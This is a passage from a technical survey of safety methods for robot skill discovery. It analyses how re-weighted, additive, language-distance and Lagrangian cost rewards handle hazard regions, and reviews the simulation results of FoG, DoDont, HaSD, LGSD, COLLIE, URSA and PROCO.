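φ̃(s′) − φ̃(s) = f(s′)(φ(s′) − φ(s)) + (f(s′) − f(s))φ(s).

Re-weighting uses the first term on the right, and the derivation leaves out the second. The second term is zero when s and s′ have the same score, so the two forms agree in the middle of a safe area. They differ at the edge of the hazard region, where the guidance is needed.

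In the corridor, the scaled function φ̃ is 5 at position 5 and 0 at position 6. The step from 5 to 6 therefore changes φ̃ by −5, but its re-weighted reward is 0. This change also breaks the rule φ̃ is supposed to satisfy, which limits the change on a step into position 6 to f(6) = 0. At α = 0, FoG's usual setting, φ also can't be recovered from φ̃ in the hazard region, because that requires dividing by f, which is zero there.

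*Do's and Don'ts*, which predates FoG, has the same gap. It makes a similar substitution with its classifier's output p(s, s′), which depends on two states, so the scaled version of φ(s) is no longer a function of s alone. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of argument but call the two forms only "nearly equivalent". This claim is safer because the forms are close wherever the weight changes slowly from state to state, but FoG's two-valued score jumps from 1 to α in a single step.

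In the corridor, the distance form would instead limit the change in φ between neighbouring positions in both directions, because a robot can cross the hazard's edge either way. The step from 8 to 9 ends in a safe state, but the step from 9 to 8 has a limit of 0, so φ must be equal at 8 and 9. φ rises from 0 to 5 over the first five positions, stays at 5 until position 9, and reaches 8 at position 12. Stopping earns 5 and walking through earns 8, with or without loops.

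So the distance form removes the loops but still rewards crossing the hazard region. It also removes the advantage that re-weighting gave to the second lane, because the total reward now depends only on where the robot starts and ends. Before discounting, a robot that crosses the region earns the same total as one that walks round it to the same spot. Discounting then favours the robot that crosses, because it gets there sooner.

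Researchers still have practical reasons to multiply. In the distance form, the score affects the robot's reward only after φ has learned to respect the new limit. *Do's and Don'ts* tested that form on a four-legged robot learning to run. Early in training, its running score dropped, and it took a long time to stand up again. Multiplication gave the robot useful guidance from the start. Luan and colleagues also multiply because their scores change during training as people label more of the robot's behaviour, and a changing limit makes φ unstable.

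Luan and colleagues' score, w(s), comes from a small set of states that people have marked bad, neutral or good. For a new state, their program finds the nearest marked state of each kind in φ's space and averages the values 0, 1 and 2, giving the closest kind the most weight. They multiply the reward by the score of the state the robot leaves:

r = w(s) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

This moves the weakness to the other side of the hazard. Suppose w is 0 inside the corridor's hazard region and 1 elsewhere. Stepping from 5 into 6 now earns 1, and stepping back from 6 to 5 subtracts nothing. A robot can use its spare steps to go in and out at the near edge, and can also reach a total of 13. A robot that enters once and stays at 6 still earns 6, more than it would by stopping at 5. Yang and colleagues evaluate w at the state reached, which is better for avoiding a place.

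### Hazards with nothing behind them

Re-weighting did keep robots out of forbidden areas, although the corridor example might seem to rule this out. The hand-written rule that did best in Yang and colleagues' tests gave safe ground a weight of 1 and hazardous ground a weight of 0, and the cheetah avoided the hazardous side completely. Hand-coded weights of this kind also did very well in *Do's and Don'ts*, so a perfect two-valued score was enough in both sets of tests.

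The hazards in those tests were laid out differently from the one in the corridor. Yang and colleagues put theirs at one side or in one corner of the floor. In *Do's and Don'ts*, the left side was hazardous and the right side safe. Neither paper describes safe ground beyond a hazard, so the robots appear to have had nothing to gain by crossing one.

Loops would not have been worthwhile either, because a loop takes two steps and earns at most 1, while walking straight ahead over open floor can earn 1 per step. Looping was worthwhile in the corridor because the robot had steps left over and nowhere further to go.

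Even here, if z points into the hazard, the robot earns 0 whether it walks in or stands still at the border, so the reward alone does not keep it out. Something else in training must lead it to favour the safe side, plausibly φ, which the cheetah experiments trained with four dimensions. Training could shape φ so that a code that earns nothing on the hazardous side comes to represent some movement on the safe side. The trained robots did favour the safe side, and this has some value if the real hazard has the same shape, such as the edge of a loading dock with nothing beyond it.

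A factory is more likely to have a forbidden strip with useful floor on both sides, such as a forklift lane. A test of re-weighting in this setting would put safe ground beyond the hazard, leave the robot time to spare, and count the steps it spends in the strip. Hand-coded scores would be best, because any steps in the strip would then come from the reward rule or the training, not CLIP.

### Adding a safety term

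Human-aligned skill discovery (HaSD), the method of Hussonnois and colleagues, adds a safety term to the skill reward:

r = w·r_pref + r_skill.

Here r_skill is a skill reward of the same form as METRA's, though it comes from an older method that measures distance directly in the state, and r_pref is a reward learned from human preferences. The weight w sets the balance between them. (Hussonnois and colleagues call it α, but it has nothing to do with FoG's α.)

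The program learns r_pref from a person's comparisons between short stretches of the robot's behaviour. A neural network assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the network until it predicts the person's choices. If the numbers for the two stretches add up to A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

A step in the hazard region can therefore have a negative value of its own, however much progress the robot makes in that step. Multiplying by a score between 0 and 1 cannot achieve this. Hussonnois and colleagues recognise the conflict that the corridor illustrates, writing that in their safety experiments the skill reward encourages the robot to cross unsafe regions while the preference reward penalises it for doing so.

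Their hazards are also closer to the corridor's. In the simplest environment, a point moves around a circular room with four hazardous areas. After skill discovery, they trained a controller to reach random goals in this room by choosing among the skills. The controller had no information about where the hazards were. It reached 98.5% of the goals with HaSD's skills, at an average safety cost of 6.7, and 99.5% with skills learned without guidance, at an average safety cost of 12.0. HaSD nearly halved the safety cost while reaching almost as many goals, but the point still entered the hazards.

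The weight w acts as a fixed penalty, and it is hard to interpret because a person's preference for one path over another doesn't specify how much skill reward to subtract for each hazard step. Hussonnois and colleagues used w = 0.2 throughout their main HaSD experiments. In most of these experiments, a formula replaced the person, and it penalized each hazard step by 1 in the circular room and by 100 in a more realistic simulator.

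A second version of the method gives w to the policy as an extra input and trains it with values from 0 to 1, so the user can choose the balance after training instead of in advance. The trained policy handled intermediate values it had not seen but failed for values outside the training range. Being able to change w after training is convenient for exploring the trade-off between variety and safety, but it also lets a user turn the safety term off.

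Collecting preferences also takes human time. With only 40 answers, HaSD's skills were about as safe as unguided ones. In a trial where the researchers gave the answers themselves, collecting 1,400 took an hour. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, replace the comparisons with labels such as "running" or "irrelevant", which they argue are more efficient when the robot has many kinds of behaviour to learn. Their method still adds its reward terms together. The new term is the logarithm of the probability that a step belongs to the wanted category, so it is 0 when the classifier is certain that the step belongs and about −4.6 when the probability is 1%. The term's weight starts at zero and rises as the labels come in.

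*Do's and Don'ts* provides some evidence against adding. It compared the two approaches on the cheetah, using the same video classifier for both, and multiplication did better than adding at every weight it tried. The paper's explanation is that multiplication controls the size of the whole reward, whereas a sum needs careful tuning to keep one term from dominating the other. Avoiding that tuning is an advantage, especially when each attempt takes a full training run. But the hazard in this comparison was the left side of the track, and the paper describes no safe ground beyond it, so the result doesn't show which rule would do better with a hazard in the middle.

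### Distance between descriptions

Language-guided skill discovery, or LGSD, leaves the form of the reward unchanged and uses the language model to set the limit on φ. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, have GPT-4 Turbo write a description of each state. A second model turns each description into an embedding, and the language distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = 1 − cos(E(s), E(s′)),

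where E(s) is the embedding of the description of s. Two states with the same description are at distance 0, and two whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.9 are at distance 0.1. Training then requires ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d(s, s′) for neighbouring states. The robot earns reward by moving through states whose descriptions keep changing.

This measure is not a proper distance, because its value between two states can be larger than the sum of its values through a third. Rho and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the limit only to single steps. The limit between two distant states is then the smallest sum of language distances along any route the robot could take between them.

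The prompt determines which differences between states earn a reward. To keep a simulated Ant in the north, Rho and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to state the robot's coordinates if y was at least 0, and otherwise to write only that the robot was in the southern area. Every state in the south therefore has the same description, so moving around there earns no reward. The resulting skills stayed in the intended half of the plane, as they did with similar prompts for the other three compass directions.

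The language model's judgement plays almost no part in this experiment, because the prompt states the rule, including the threshold, and GPT-4 Turbo only applies it. FoG's generated function for the Ant does the same with one comparison in code. Rho and colleagues reduce the number of queries by rounding states to a grid and reusing earlier answers, which partly addresses Yang and colleagues' objection to the cost of querying at every step.

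With the language distance, movement inside the hazard region also earns no reward, but entering the region isn't penalized. In the corridor, positions 6 to 8 would share one description and every other position would have its own. Suppose each change of description counts as 1. Stopping at 5 then earns 5, stepping into 6 brings the total to 6, and walking through to 12 earns 10. Loops earn nothing, since the reward is again a difference in φ, but the robot gains by entering the hazard and gains more by crossing it. With real embeddings, the border might count for more than an ordinary step, because "located in the southern area" differs in wording from a pair of coordinates, while two pairs of coordinates differ only in their numbers. The Ant's forbidden half-plane, like FoG's hazards, had no safe ground beyond it.

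In later tasks, where the Ant used its skills to reach goals, Rho and colleagues also ended the episode as soon as the robot's torso dropped below 0.31 metres. They believe this encouraged it to walk instead of roll. Ending an episode early removes any reward the robot could have earned afterwards. If the corridor's episode ended at the first hazard step, a robot under FoG's rule with α = 0 would earn 5 whether it stopped or went in. It would therefore no longer gain by crossing, though it would still get no reward for staying out.

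Researchers have since used the language distance to measure skills after training. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), a vision-language model describes videos of the skills, and the average distance between the descriptions is used to score their variety. The paper warns that two skills can be distinct without either having a clear meaning. They can also be distinct because one is dangerous. A robot that can run and somersault would probably score higher than one that can only run in two directions.

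## What the re-weighting experiments found

In simulation, FoG greatly reduced flipping and made robots favour the safe side of the floor. But a hand-written score was better at keeping them out of forbidden areas, and FoG failed when it had to handle both posture and location at once.

Yang and colleagues tested FoG on five simulated robots. HalfCheetah and Ant learned from lists of numbers, while Cheetah, Quadruped and Humanoid learned from camera images. HalfCheetah and Cheetah are versions of the same two-legged robot. Each experiment had three training runs with different random seeds, which is few for methods whose results can vary a lot between runs.

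The experiments compared FoG with six other methods, though not every experiment included all six. METRA and an older method, LSD, use no guidance. METRA+ multiplies METRA's reward by a hand-written score, and DoDont and DoDont+ multiply it by the output of a video classifier. FR-SAC trains a policy on CLIP's score alone, without any skill reward.

### Flipping

FoG's clearest success was on HalfCheetah, where a language model had written the flip test as code. According to notes in an earlier draft by Yang and colleagues, METRA flipped in 56%, 56% and 83% of episodes in its three runs, while FoG had no flips in any of its three runs.

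The zeros also suggest that the training runs used a correct flip test. HalfCheetah's state had 18 numbers in these experiments, so the angle of the front tip is at position 2. The function printed in the paper's appendix reads position 1, which would be the height, but the version in the draft reads position 2. If the runs had tested the height, FoG would have had almost no guidance and should have flipped about as often as METRA.

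The image-based Cheetah was a harder test, because the score came from CLIP's comparison of each frame with two sentences.

| Method | Episodes with a flip | Did the robot travel? |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | Over 70% | Yes |
| DoDont+ | 50% | Yes |
| DoDont | Over 35% | Yes |
| FoG | Lowest of all (no percentage in the text) | Yes |
| LSD, FR-SAC | Rare | Hardly |

A robot that stays in place has few chances to flip, so the low flip rates for LSD and FR-SAC are weak evidence of safety. FoG's result is more impressive because its robot covered about as much ground as METRA's.

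The table omits METRA+ because Yang and colleagues describe its behaviour inconsistently. Their text groups it with the methods that hardly moved and rarely flipped, but a figure caption says that it travelled and often flipped. Its score was a reward for running minus a penalty for flipping. *Do's and Don'ts* had found the same formula unsatisfactory on this robot, and suggests that the two terms interfered with each other because a cheetah has to move to earn the running reward, but its early attempts to move sometimes trigger the flipping penalty. This is evidence against the formula, but it doesn't show that a simple hand-written flip test would fail. A simple test written by a language model worked perfectly on HalfCheetah.

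Yang and colleagues also trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing a new Cheetah skill every 50 steps. It learned faster with FoG's skills than with the other methods' skills. They measured how well the controller reached its goals, but not how often the robot flipped on the way.

The Humanoid experiments tested whether CLIP could guide a robot towards a posture that is hard to define. Ten people watched pairs of videos, one from FoG and one from METRA, and picked FoG's robot as the more "twisted" 90% of the time. In a second test, the researchers hung the robot from a string, because no existing skill discovery method could teach the image-based Humanoid to stand up. People said FoG's robot looked more like it was running 70% of the time. Neither posture is a hazard, but the results support using CLIP for postures that people recognise and cannot easily put into a formula.

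### Forbidden areas

The Ant's score also came from a line of code, and FoG's Ant always went north, as intended. For the image-based Cheetah and Quadruped, CLIP had to recognise the forbidden area by the colour of the floor. Yang and colleagues measured the results by safe state coverage, a metric introduced in *Do's and Don'ts*. It is the number of safe floor cells the robot visited minus the number of hazardous ones it visited.

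METRA+ did best on both robots. On Cheetah, it avoided the forbidden side completely. FoG strongly preferred the safe side, and the other methods failed. On Quadruped, FoG and DoDont both learned to avoid the forbidden corner, while METRA went everywhere, including that corner.

For forbidden areas, METRA+ uses the same reward rule and the same two weights as FoG with α = 0, so CLIP's mistakes about the floor most likely explain why METRA+ avoids these areas completely while FoG shows only a strong preference for avoiding them. Yang and colleagues accept that a perfect hand-written score could beat FoG, but argue that such scores are usually hard to write. They are hard to write for a twisted humanoid, but not for a forbidden area with known coordinates.

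Safe state coverage can also favour the less safe robot. A robot that visits 30 safe cells and 5 hazardous ones scores 25, while one that visits 20 safe cells and no hazardous ones scores 20.

### Setting α, and asking for two things at once

On the image-based Cheetah, Yang and colleagues tried α at 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and flipping increased as α rose, as the reward formula predicts. To earn as much reward as an upright run, a rolling cheetah must be 1.67 times as fast at α = 0, but only 1.25 times as fast at 0.5 and 1.09 times at 0.8.

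But setting α to 0 is not always safest. With α = 0, the Quadruped trained not to flip stayed near its starting point and still flipped in some episodes, though fewer than 20%. With α = 0.1, it stopped flipping and explored much more widely. Coverage in the three runs was 12, 11 and 22 cells with α = 0, and 57, 53 and 92 cells with α = 0.1, according to notes in the draft by Yang and colleagues.

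A likely reason is that a four-legged robot tumbles before it can walk. With α = 0, it earns nothing for any step that ends upside down, so its first attempts to travel bring little reward and it may never learn to move. With α = 0.1, tumbling in the right direction earns a tenth of the usual reward, so the robot first learns to travel and later learns to stay upright for the full reward.

Too much leniency also does harm. In one variant of DoDont, *Do's and Don'ts* raised every classifier output below 0.5 to 0.5, so that bad behaviour kept half its reward. The Quadruped's running score dropped early in training and took a long time to recover. The best α for this robot therefore seems to lie between 0 and 0.5. Re-weighting has only this one number to tune, but finding the best value takes extra training runs.

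Flipping increased when CLIP scored frames less often, but scoring every 20th frame, or only ten frames in a 200-step episode, worked about as well as scoring every 10th. Yang and colleagues explain that the Cheetah moves smoothly, so neighbouring frames would get similar scores. A hazard that lasts only a few steps would be easier to miss at this interval.

The method could not handle two conditions at once. The Cheetah was supposed to stay upright and keep off the right-hand side of the track. It learned not to flip, but it did not avoid the right-hand side at all. The sentences about floor colour had worked when used alone, so the wording is probably not to blame. The paper's explanation is that several conditions restrict exploration too much, and that a robot may then ignore one condition, or ignore all of them and stand still. This result is preliminary and comes from one robot, but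 it is a serious problem for a safety method because a factory robot has more than one thing to avoid.

FR-SAC, which was trained only on CLIP's scores, learned to hold a static posture. Yang and colleagues blame noise in the scores, but standing still can be optimal under that reward. If the floor under the robot is blue and blue counts as safe, the robot gets a good score at every step without moving. FR-SAC also learned just one skill, so it could never have covered much ground in many directions. Its failure shows that a safety score can't replace the skill reward for travelling, but is weaker evidence of how noisy CLIP's scores are.

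### Random and systematic errors

CLIP makes mistakes, so Yang and colleagues tested how many FoG could tolerate. They reversed each 0-or-1 score with probability b. The Cheetah flipped more as b rose, but its coverage stayed at 29 until b reached 0.5, when it fell to 26.7.

Moderate noise did not ruin the training because the policy learns from many visits to similar states, so it responds mostly to their average weights. With α = 0, a safe state scores 1 with probability 1 − b and 0 otherwise, so its average weight is 1 − b. An undesirable state's average weight is b. Dividing both by 1 − b gives safe states a weight of 1 and undesirable states a weight of b/(1 − b). On average, random noise therefore has the same effect as a larger α combined with a smaller overall reward.

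| b | Average weight, safe state | Average weight, undesirable state | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Safe states get a higher weight than unsafe ones as long as b is below 0.5. At 0.5, the score carries no information and FoG becomes METRA with half the reward. The noise test therefore nearly repeats the test of α. A little random noise might have helped the Quadruped, since b = 0.09 is equivalent to an α of about 0.1.

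None of this applies to an error that recurs whenever the robot is in the same situation. Suppose a score function classifies 1,000 frames of a flipped cheetah, 900 on blue floor and 100 on orange, and gets 90% right. If the 100 errors are random, flipping earns about a tenth of the normal reward on either floor. If all 100 errors are orange-floor frames marked as safe, flipping on orange floor earns the full reward, and further training will not average the mistake away.

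Training can then make the systematic error worse. It favours actions that earn reward, so it pushes the policy to flip on the orange floor instead of the blue, and flips on orange may soon make up far more than a tenth of the total. An impact statement in the draft by Yang and colleagues warns more generally that robots may act in unexpected ways to maximise a foundation model's scores.

CLIP's errors are at least partly systematic, because it always gives the same frame the same score. Some will average out across neighbouring frames, since the scores vary so much from one to the next. But if CLIP wrongly scores a whole class of postures as standing, the robot gets the wrong score every time it adopts one. The noise test shows that FoG tolerates random errors, but not how well it handles the systematic errors CLIP is likely to make.

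Luan and colleagues ran a somewhat more realistic test with their own label-based method, COLLIE. They gave random labels to states in a band around the border of the hazard region, where a person would be least sure, and wrong labels stayed in the data. With a band one unit wide, safe state coverage fell by 19% when the Ant had to stay in the north, and hardly changed when it had to stay within a set range. These results are reassuring about labeling errors near the border, but every state well inside the hazard region still had its correct label.

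### The dispute over DoDont's classifier

The DoDont classifier that judged by floor colour is a real example of systematic error. If its errors on its videos had been random, they would have been equivalent to an α of only about 0.03, yet the Cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes.

Whether this counts against DoDont is disputed. *Do's and Don'ts* had warned of this shortcut and avoided it by using a plain floor and giving the policy numerical states. Yang and colleagues gave images to both the classifier and the policy, and call this the fair comparison because FoG uses only images.

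The comparison is fair for a robot with only a camera. But many robots have joint sensors and can measure their own posture, and for them we can learn little from the 35% figure about DoDont as it was designed.

DoDont worked well in its original arrangement. *Do's and Don'ts* reports results from four runs of each experiment. Quadruped mostly rolled when trained with METRA, but learned to run upright with DoDont. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. One good video and one bad one were enough to teach it to run. When the bad examples were videos of rolling and flipping, both Cheetah and Quadruped learned to run and largely avoided those movements.

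When the left side of the floor was hazardous, DoDont kept mainly to the right, but a hand-written score again did better. Two research groups have now found that hand-written scores work best for forbidden areas. Neither had any reason to favour that result, since one was promoting the use of videos and the other the use of language models.

DoDont also did not reliably avoid forbidden areas in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It succeeded on Quadruped but failed on Cheetah, where the classifier distinguished left from right but gave uncertain predictions for the states at the start of an episode. Yang and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty discouraged early exploration. Every episode begins in those states, so even a small error there affects every skill.

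### Preferences and prompts

HaSD adds a preference reward to the skill reward. Hussonnois and colleagues tested it in a square room with four hazardous areas, using five simulated robots: a point, a car, a racing car, a four-legged robot called Doggo and an Ant. In place of human judgements, they used a formula that favoured paths going far from the start, avoiding the hazards and staying inside the room.

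For the point and the racing car, HaSD balanced coverage and safety better than LSD, which covered a lot of ground but did not avoid the hazards. For the other three robots, LSD failed to learn useful skills. Those robots incurred little safety cost under LSD because they hardly went anywhere, and HaSD had to rely mostly on the preference reward to get them moving. Only the experiments with the point and the car, therefore, really tested whether preferences can restrain a robot that already explores well.

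In their goal-reaching test in the simpler, circular room, the choice of best method depends on how much safety matters. A rival method that first maximises the preference reward and then looks for variety reached only 68.9% of the goals, compared with 98.5% for HaSD, but its average cost was lower, at 3.9 compared with 6.7. Hussonnois and colleagues add each method's rank for goals to its rank for cost, which puts HaSD first. If entering a hazard could destroy the robot, the rival might be the better choice.

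The researchers also replaced the formula with a model trained on their own answers and got similar though noisier results. But they knew the task well, and the model learned from their answers before skill training began. The experiments therefore did not show that an ordinary user could notice a new danger during training and correct it, which was the main argument for having a person in the loop.

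Rho and colleagues plot the paths of 150 randomly chosen skills for each prompt as evidence that LGSD's prompts kept the Ant in the intended half of the plane, but they do not give a violation rate. They used similar prompts to make a robot arm push a cube into one half of a table. The arm pushed the cube into the correct half but did not reach all of that half. They attribute this to the difficulty of pushing an object a long way, since the arm has to keep changing its point of contact.

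In a different prompt that gave the arm more freedom, GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to describe the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and after that only the cube's position. The arm moved the cube half a metre on average, five times as far as with the next best method. This is good evidence that a prompt can direct exploration towards something useful. It is weaker evidence about hazards, because the language model was never asked to recognise one.

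Yang and colleagues also tried FoG on a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. Sentences such as "robotic arm is on the right of the scene" shifted the arm's movements to different areas, but the researchers found no way to use the resulting skills to do kitchen tasks better.

### Later tests, and what remains untested

In 2026, Luan and colleagues tested re-weighting on more varied hazards. Their comparison included both METRA and a hand-designed weight, as well as a version of DoDont that learned from the same few labels as COLLIE instead of from prepared videos. It did not include FoG, and no independent test of FoG appears to have been published. A program containing the rules supplied the labels, usually for 40 short stretches of behaviour. The table shows the share of visited cells that were safe, averaged over five runs.

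| Task for the Ant | METRA | DoDont with few labels | COLLIE | Hand-designed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | 20.4% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| Stay within a set range | 23.9% | 36.7% | 80.9% | 94.3% |
| Avoid a hole | 74.7% | 83.2% | 90.6% | 98.9% |

All three guided methods succeeded at keeping the Ant in the north, a task much like the hazard tests for FoG. Their results differed on the other tasks. The classifier did badly when the safe area was bounded on every side, although it might have done better with proper videos.

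The most worrying result came from Safety Gym, another environment, where the robot had to avoid hazardous areas. Even with the hand-designed weight, only 37% of the cells it visited were safe, compared with 28% for METRA. Scoring errors can't explain the low percentage, because the designer set the weight directly. One possible reason is the weakness shown in the corridor example. The same rule worked in the hole experiment, which had a different layout, so the layout may matter as much as the quality of the score.

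These percentages measure the share of visited cells that were safe, not the rate of violations. A robot can flip in most episodes even if most of the cells it visits count as safe. On HalfCheetah, Luan and colleagues found that 89% of the cells METRA visited were safe when flipping was the hazard, but in the FoG experiments, METRA flipped in more than half of its episodes on the same kind of robot.

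FoG, DoDont, HaSD, LGSD and COLLIE have been shown to work only in simulation. Unlike the simulation, a physical trial of FoG would test whether CLIP can judge real camera images, with changing light and clutter, and whether the trained skills work with real motors and friction. The Go1's fall at the starting line in Ma and colleagues' experiment shows how much real motors and friction can matter.

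## Using the model's judgement as a cost with a budget

Re-weighting does not limit the time a robot spends in the hazard region, and the fixed penalty needed to keep the robot out depends on the layout (more than 7/3 per hazard step in the corridor example, and more than 17/3 in a longer corridor). In Lagrangian training, the designer sets a budget for the average cost, and the training program finds the penalty by raising it until the robot's average cost is within the budget. FoG's score f(s) could supply the cost, as c(s) = 1 − f(s) with α = 0.

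Language models have supplied usable cost signals in simulation, especially when researchers could check them against known violations. The most direct attempt to use CLIP's score to adjust the penalty weight barely changed the weight.

### How training sets the price

Lagrangian training combines the reward, the cost and the budget in one quantity,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of cost. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it. Each round has four steps:

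1. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program records the reward and cost of every step.
2. The program averages the total cost per episode and subtracts the budget d.
3. It updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(mean cost − d)), where η is the step size.
4. It updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

Many programs also train a cost critic, a network that predicts the future cost from each state. The policy can then learn to avoid states that lead up to a violation as well as the violation itself.

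*SafeDojo* (2026) uses this loop to train a robot arm to avoid obstacles, with a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. If the mean cost of a batch is 0.6, λ rises by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the mean cost is 0.1, λ falls by 0.005. The maximum in step 3 stops λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward harm. Hussonnois and colleagues warn about the same mistake in their own method, where a negative weight on the preference reward can produce skills that go against human values.

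The corridor example shows how this differs from a fixed weight. Stopping before the hazard earns 5, and crossing it earns 12 but takes three hazard steps. Suppose the budget is 0.5 hazard steps per episode, η is 0.5, and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ in every round.

| Round | λ | Crossing earns, after the charge | Robot's choice | Hazard steps | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
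| 1 | 0 | 12 | Cross | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 8.25 | Cross | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Stop | 0 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 5.25 | Cross | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Stop | 0 | 3.25 |

The designer did not need to calculate the threshold of 7/3. In the longer corridor, the same procedure would raise λ above 17/3 after five rounds. A fixed weight of 3 would keep the robot out of the first hazard but send it through the second.

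But λ does not settle. After round 5 it falls by 0.25 per round until round 10, when it is back at 2.25 and the robot crosses again. From round 4 onwards the robot crosses in one round out of six, which averages exactly 0.5 hazard steps per episode. This average meets the budget, but each individual policy either exceeds it or is more cautious than necessary. If training ended with the policy from round 4, the robot would cross every time.

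A real policy changes more gradually and can act at random, so it may settle on crossing in one episode out of six, which the budget also allows. With a budget of zero, λ in this example would rise to 3 after two rounds and stay there, and the robot would always stop. But a robot that is still exploring will sometimes enter the hazard, and with a zero budget each such step raises λ permanently. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises Lagrangian training both for leaving some violations and for making robots overcautious.

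### A limit for every skill

A robot with many skills needs a separate hazard limit for each one. Suppose one skill code in 20 sends the robot into a running machine for ten steps, and the other 19 keep it clear. The average over all codes is 0.5 hazard steps per episode. This meets a budget of 0.5, but the robot still enters the machine every time it uses that one skill.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) introduces URSA, a method that constrains each skill separately. It defines a skill as the average of some feature of the robot's behaviour, such as the share of time each foot is on the ground. Unlike METRA, it also gives a task reward for moving forward. URSA learned to control a physical Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, from five hours of data.

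A person defines the safe states by hand, without a language model. A formula rates how upright the torso is, and a state is safe if the rating is above 0.7. The cost is

c = 0.7 − uprightness.

A cost critic C(s, z) predicts the discounted total of this cost from state s under skill z, and training aims for C(s, z) ≤ 0 for every skill.

The multipliers also depend on the skill. One neural network takes s and z and outputs λ₂, the weight on safety, and another outputs λ₁, the weight on performing the requested skill accurately. Both weights are between 0 and 1. The policy maximises

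(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)V − λ₁(1 − λ₂)(D − δ) − λ₂C,

where V is the predicted reward, D is the distance between the robot's behaviour and the requested skill, and δ is the distance allowed. When λ₂ is 1, only safety counts. As λ₂ falls, the robot returns to practising the skill, and once it performs the skill accurately, λ₁ falls too and the reward takes over.

Separate multipliers could also help when a robot has to meet two conditions at once, which is where FoG failed. If each condition had its own budget and multiplier, a condition's multiplier would keep rising for as long as the robot exceeded that condition's budget.

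URSA's cost has a weakness that a designer could easily copy. It is negative when the robot is upright, so upright steps can offset steps spent on its back. If uprightness is 1 for a level torso and 0 for a robot on its back, an upright step has a cost of −0.3 and a step on the back has a cost of 0.7. Seven upright steps then offset three on the back, so before discounting, the robot could spend 30% of its time on its back without breaking the constraint. In a second experiment, Grillotti and colleagues prevented this by using a cost that never goes below zero. They report how varied the skills were, how well the robot coped with damaged legs and how accurately it followed speed commands, but not how often it fell.

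Kim and colleagues introduced safety-aware skill discovery in 2023. According to *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), efforts to make skill discovery safer often trade safety against the variety of skills and the size of problem the method can handle. Grillotti and colleagues name learning the safety boundary from data, instead of defining it by hand, as a next step. A language model is one way to get such a boundary without collecting data from accidents.

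### Costs from sentences

Researchers were turning sentences into costs before large language models were widely available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020, a different group from FoG's Yang and colleagues) describes a trained constraint interpreter. It takes a sentence and the robot's view of a grid world, and produces a mask that marks each visible cell as forbidden or allowed. It also predicts the budget from the sentence. In one example, the robot is told that it has special shoes and can walk on lava up to five times, so the interpreter should mark the lava cells and predict a budget of 5.

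Other sentences set a minimum distance from an object, or forbid something only after an earlier event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." The interpreter needs a memory of the states the robot has visited to apply these rules. FoG's score could not express such a rule because it is based on one state at a time.

In the first stage of training, a robot moves at random while the simulator reports the true violations, and the interpreter learns to predict them from the text. In the second, the policy learns with a constrained algorithm that uses the interpreter's predictions as its cost. Yang, Hu and colleagues collected 984 sentences from online workers for the grid world, and tested the robot on sentences and rewards it had not seen in training. The robot earned up to 11 times as much reward as earlier methods, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The researchers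 could also impose several rules at once by adding the masks, without retraining the policy.

The interpreter needs the simulator's true violations in the first stage, so someone must already have coded the hazards. It generalizes to new wordings of known kinds of rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removes the need for true costs. Pretrained models compare the rule with a text description of what the robot observes, and predict a violation when the result passes a threshold. The policies became safer but were sometimes overcautious, because the predictor mistook risky but permitted actions for violations.

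*From Text to Trajectory* (2024) addresses rules that apply to a whole episode. Its method learns to match sentences with recorded paths, then estimates how much each step contributed to a violation. Without these estimates, the robot would learn only at the end of the episode that something had gone wrong. The method violated constraints less often than training with a standard cost function, but it did not eliminate violations.

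A language model can also write the cost as code, as it did for FoG's flip test. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for robots that must learn only from recordings with few or no accidents. Its method, PROCO, gives the language model a written description of the state variables and the constraint, and tells it to write a cost function stricter than the constraint.

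PROCO then tests the function on data. The function has to flag all of the recorded unsafe states in the test, of which there are up to 100, and the share of safe states it flags has to fall within a set range. If it fails, PROCO sends the results back to the language model for another attempt. This test, which FoG lacks, would catch most of the errors described earlier, such as reading the wrong number from the state. It needs some recorded violations, but far fewer than learning the hazard from data alone would.

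A robot moving quickly towards a wall may already be unable to stop, even though it has not yet violated a constraint. To find states from which a violation is unavoidable, PROCO learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates what would happen next, and applies the cost function to the result. A stricter cost function widens the hazard region, so the simulation needs fewer steps to reach a violation and makes smaller errors. PROCO uses neither a multiplier nor a positive budget, because it aims for a total cost of zero.

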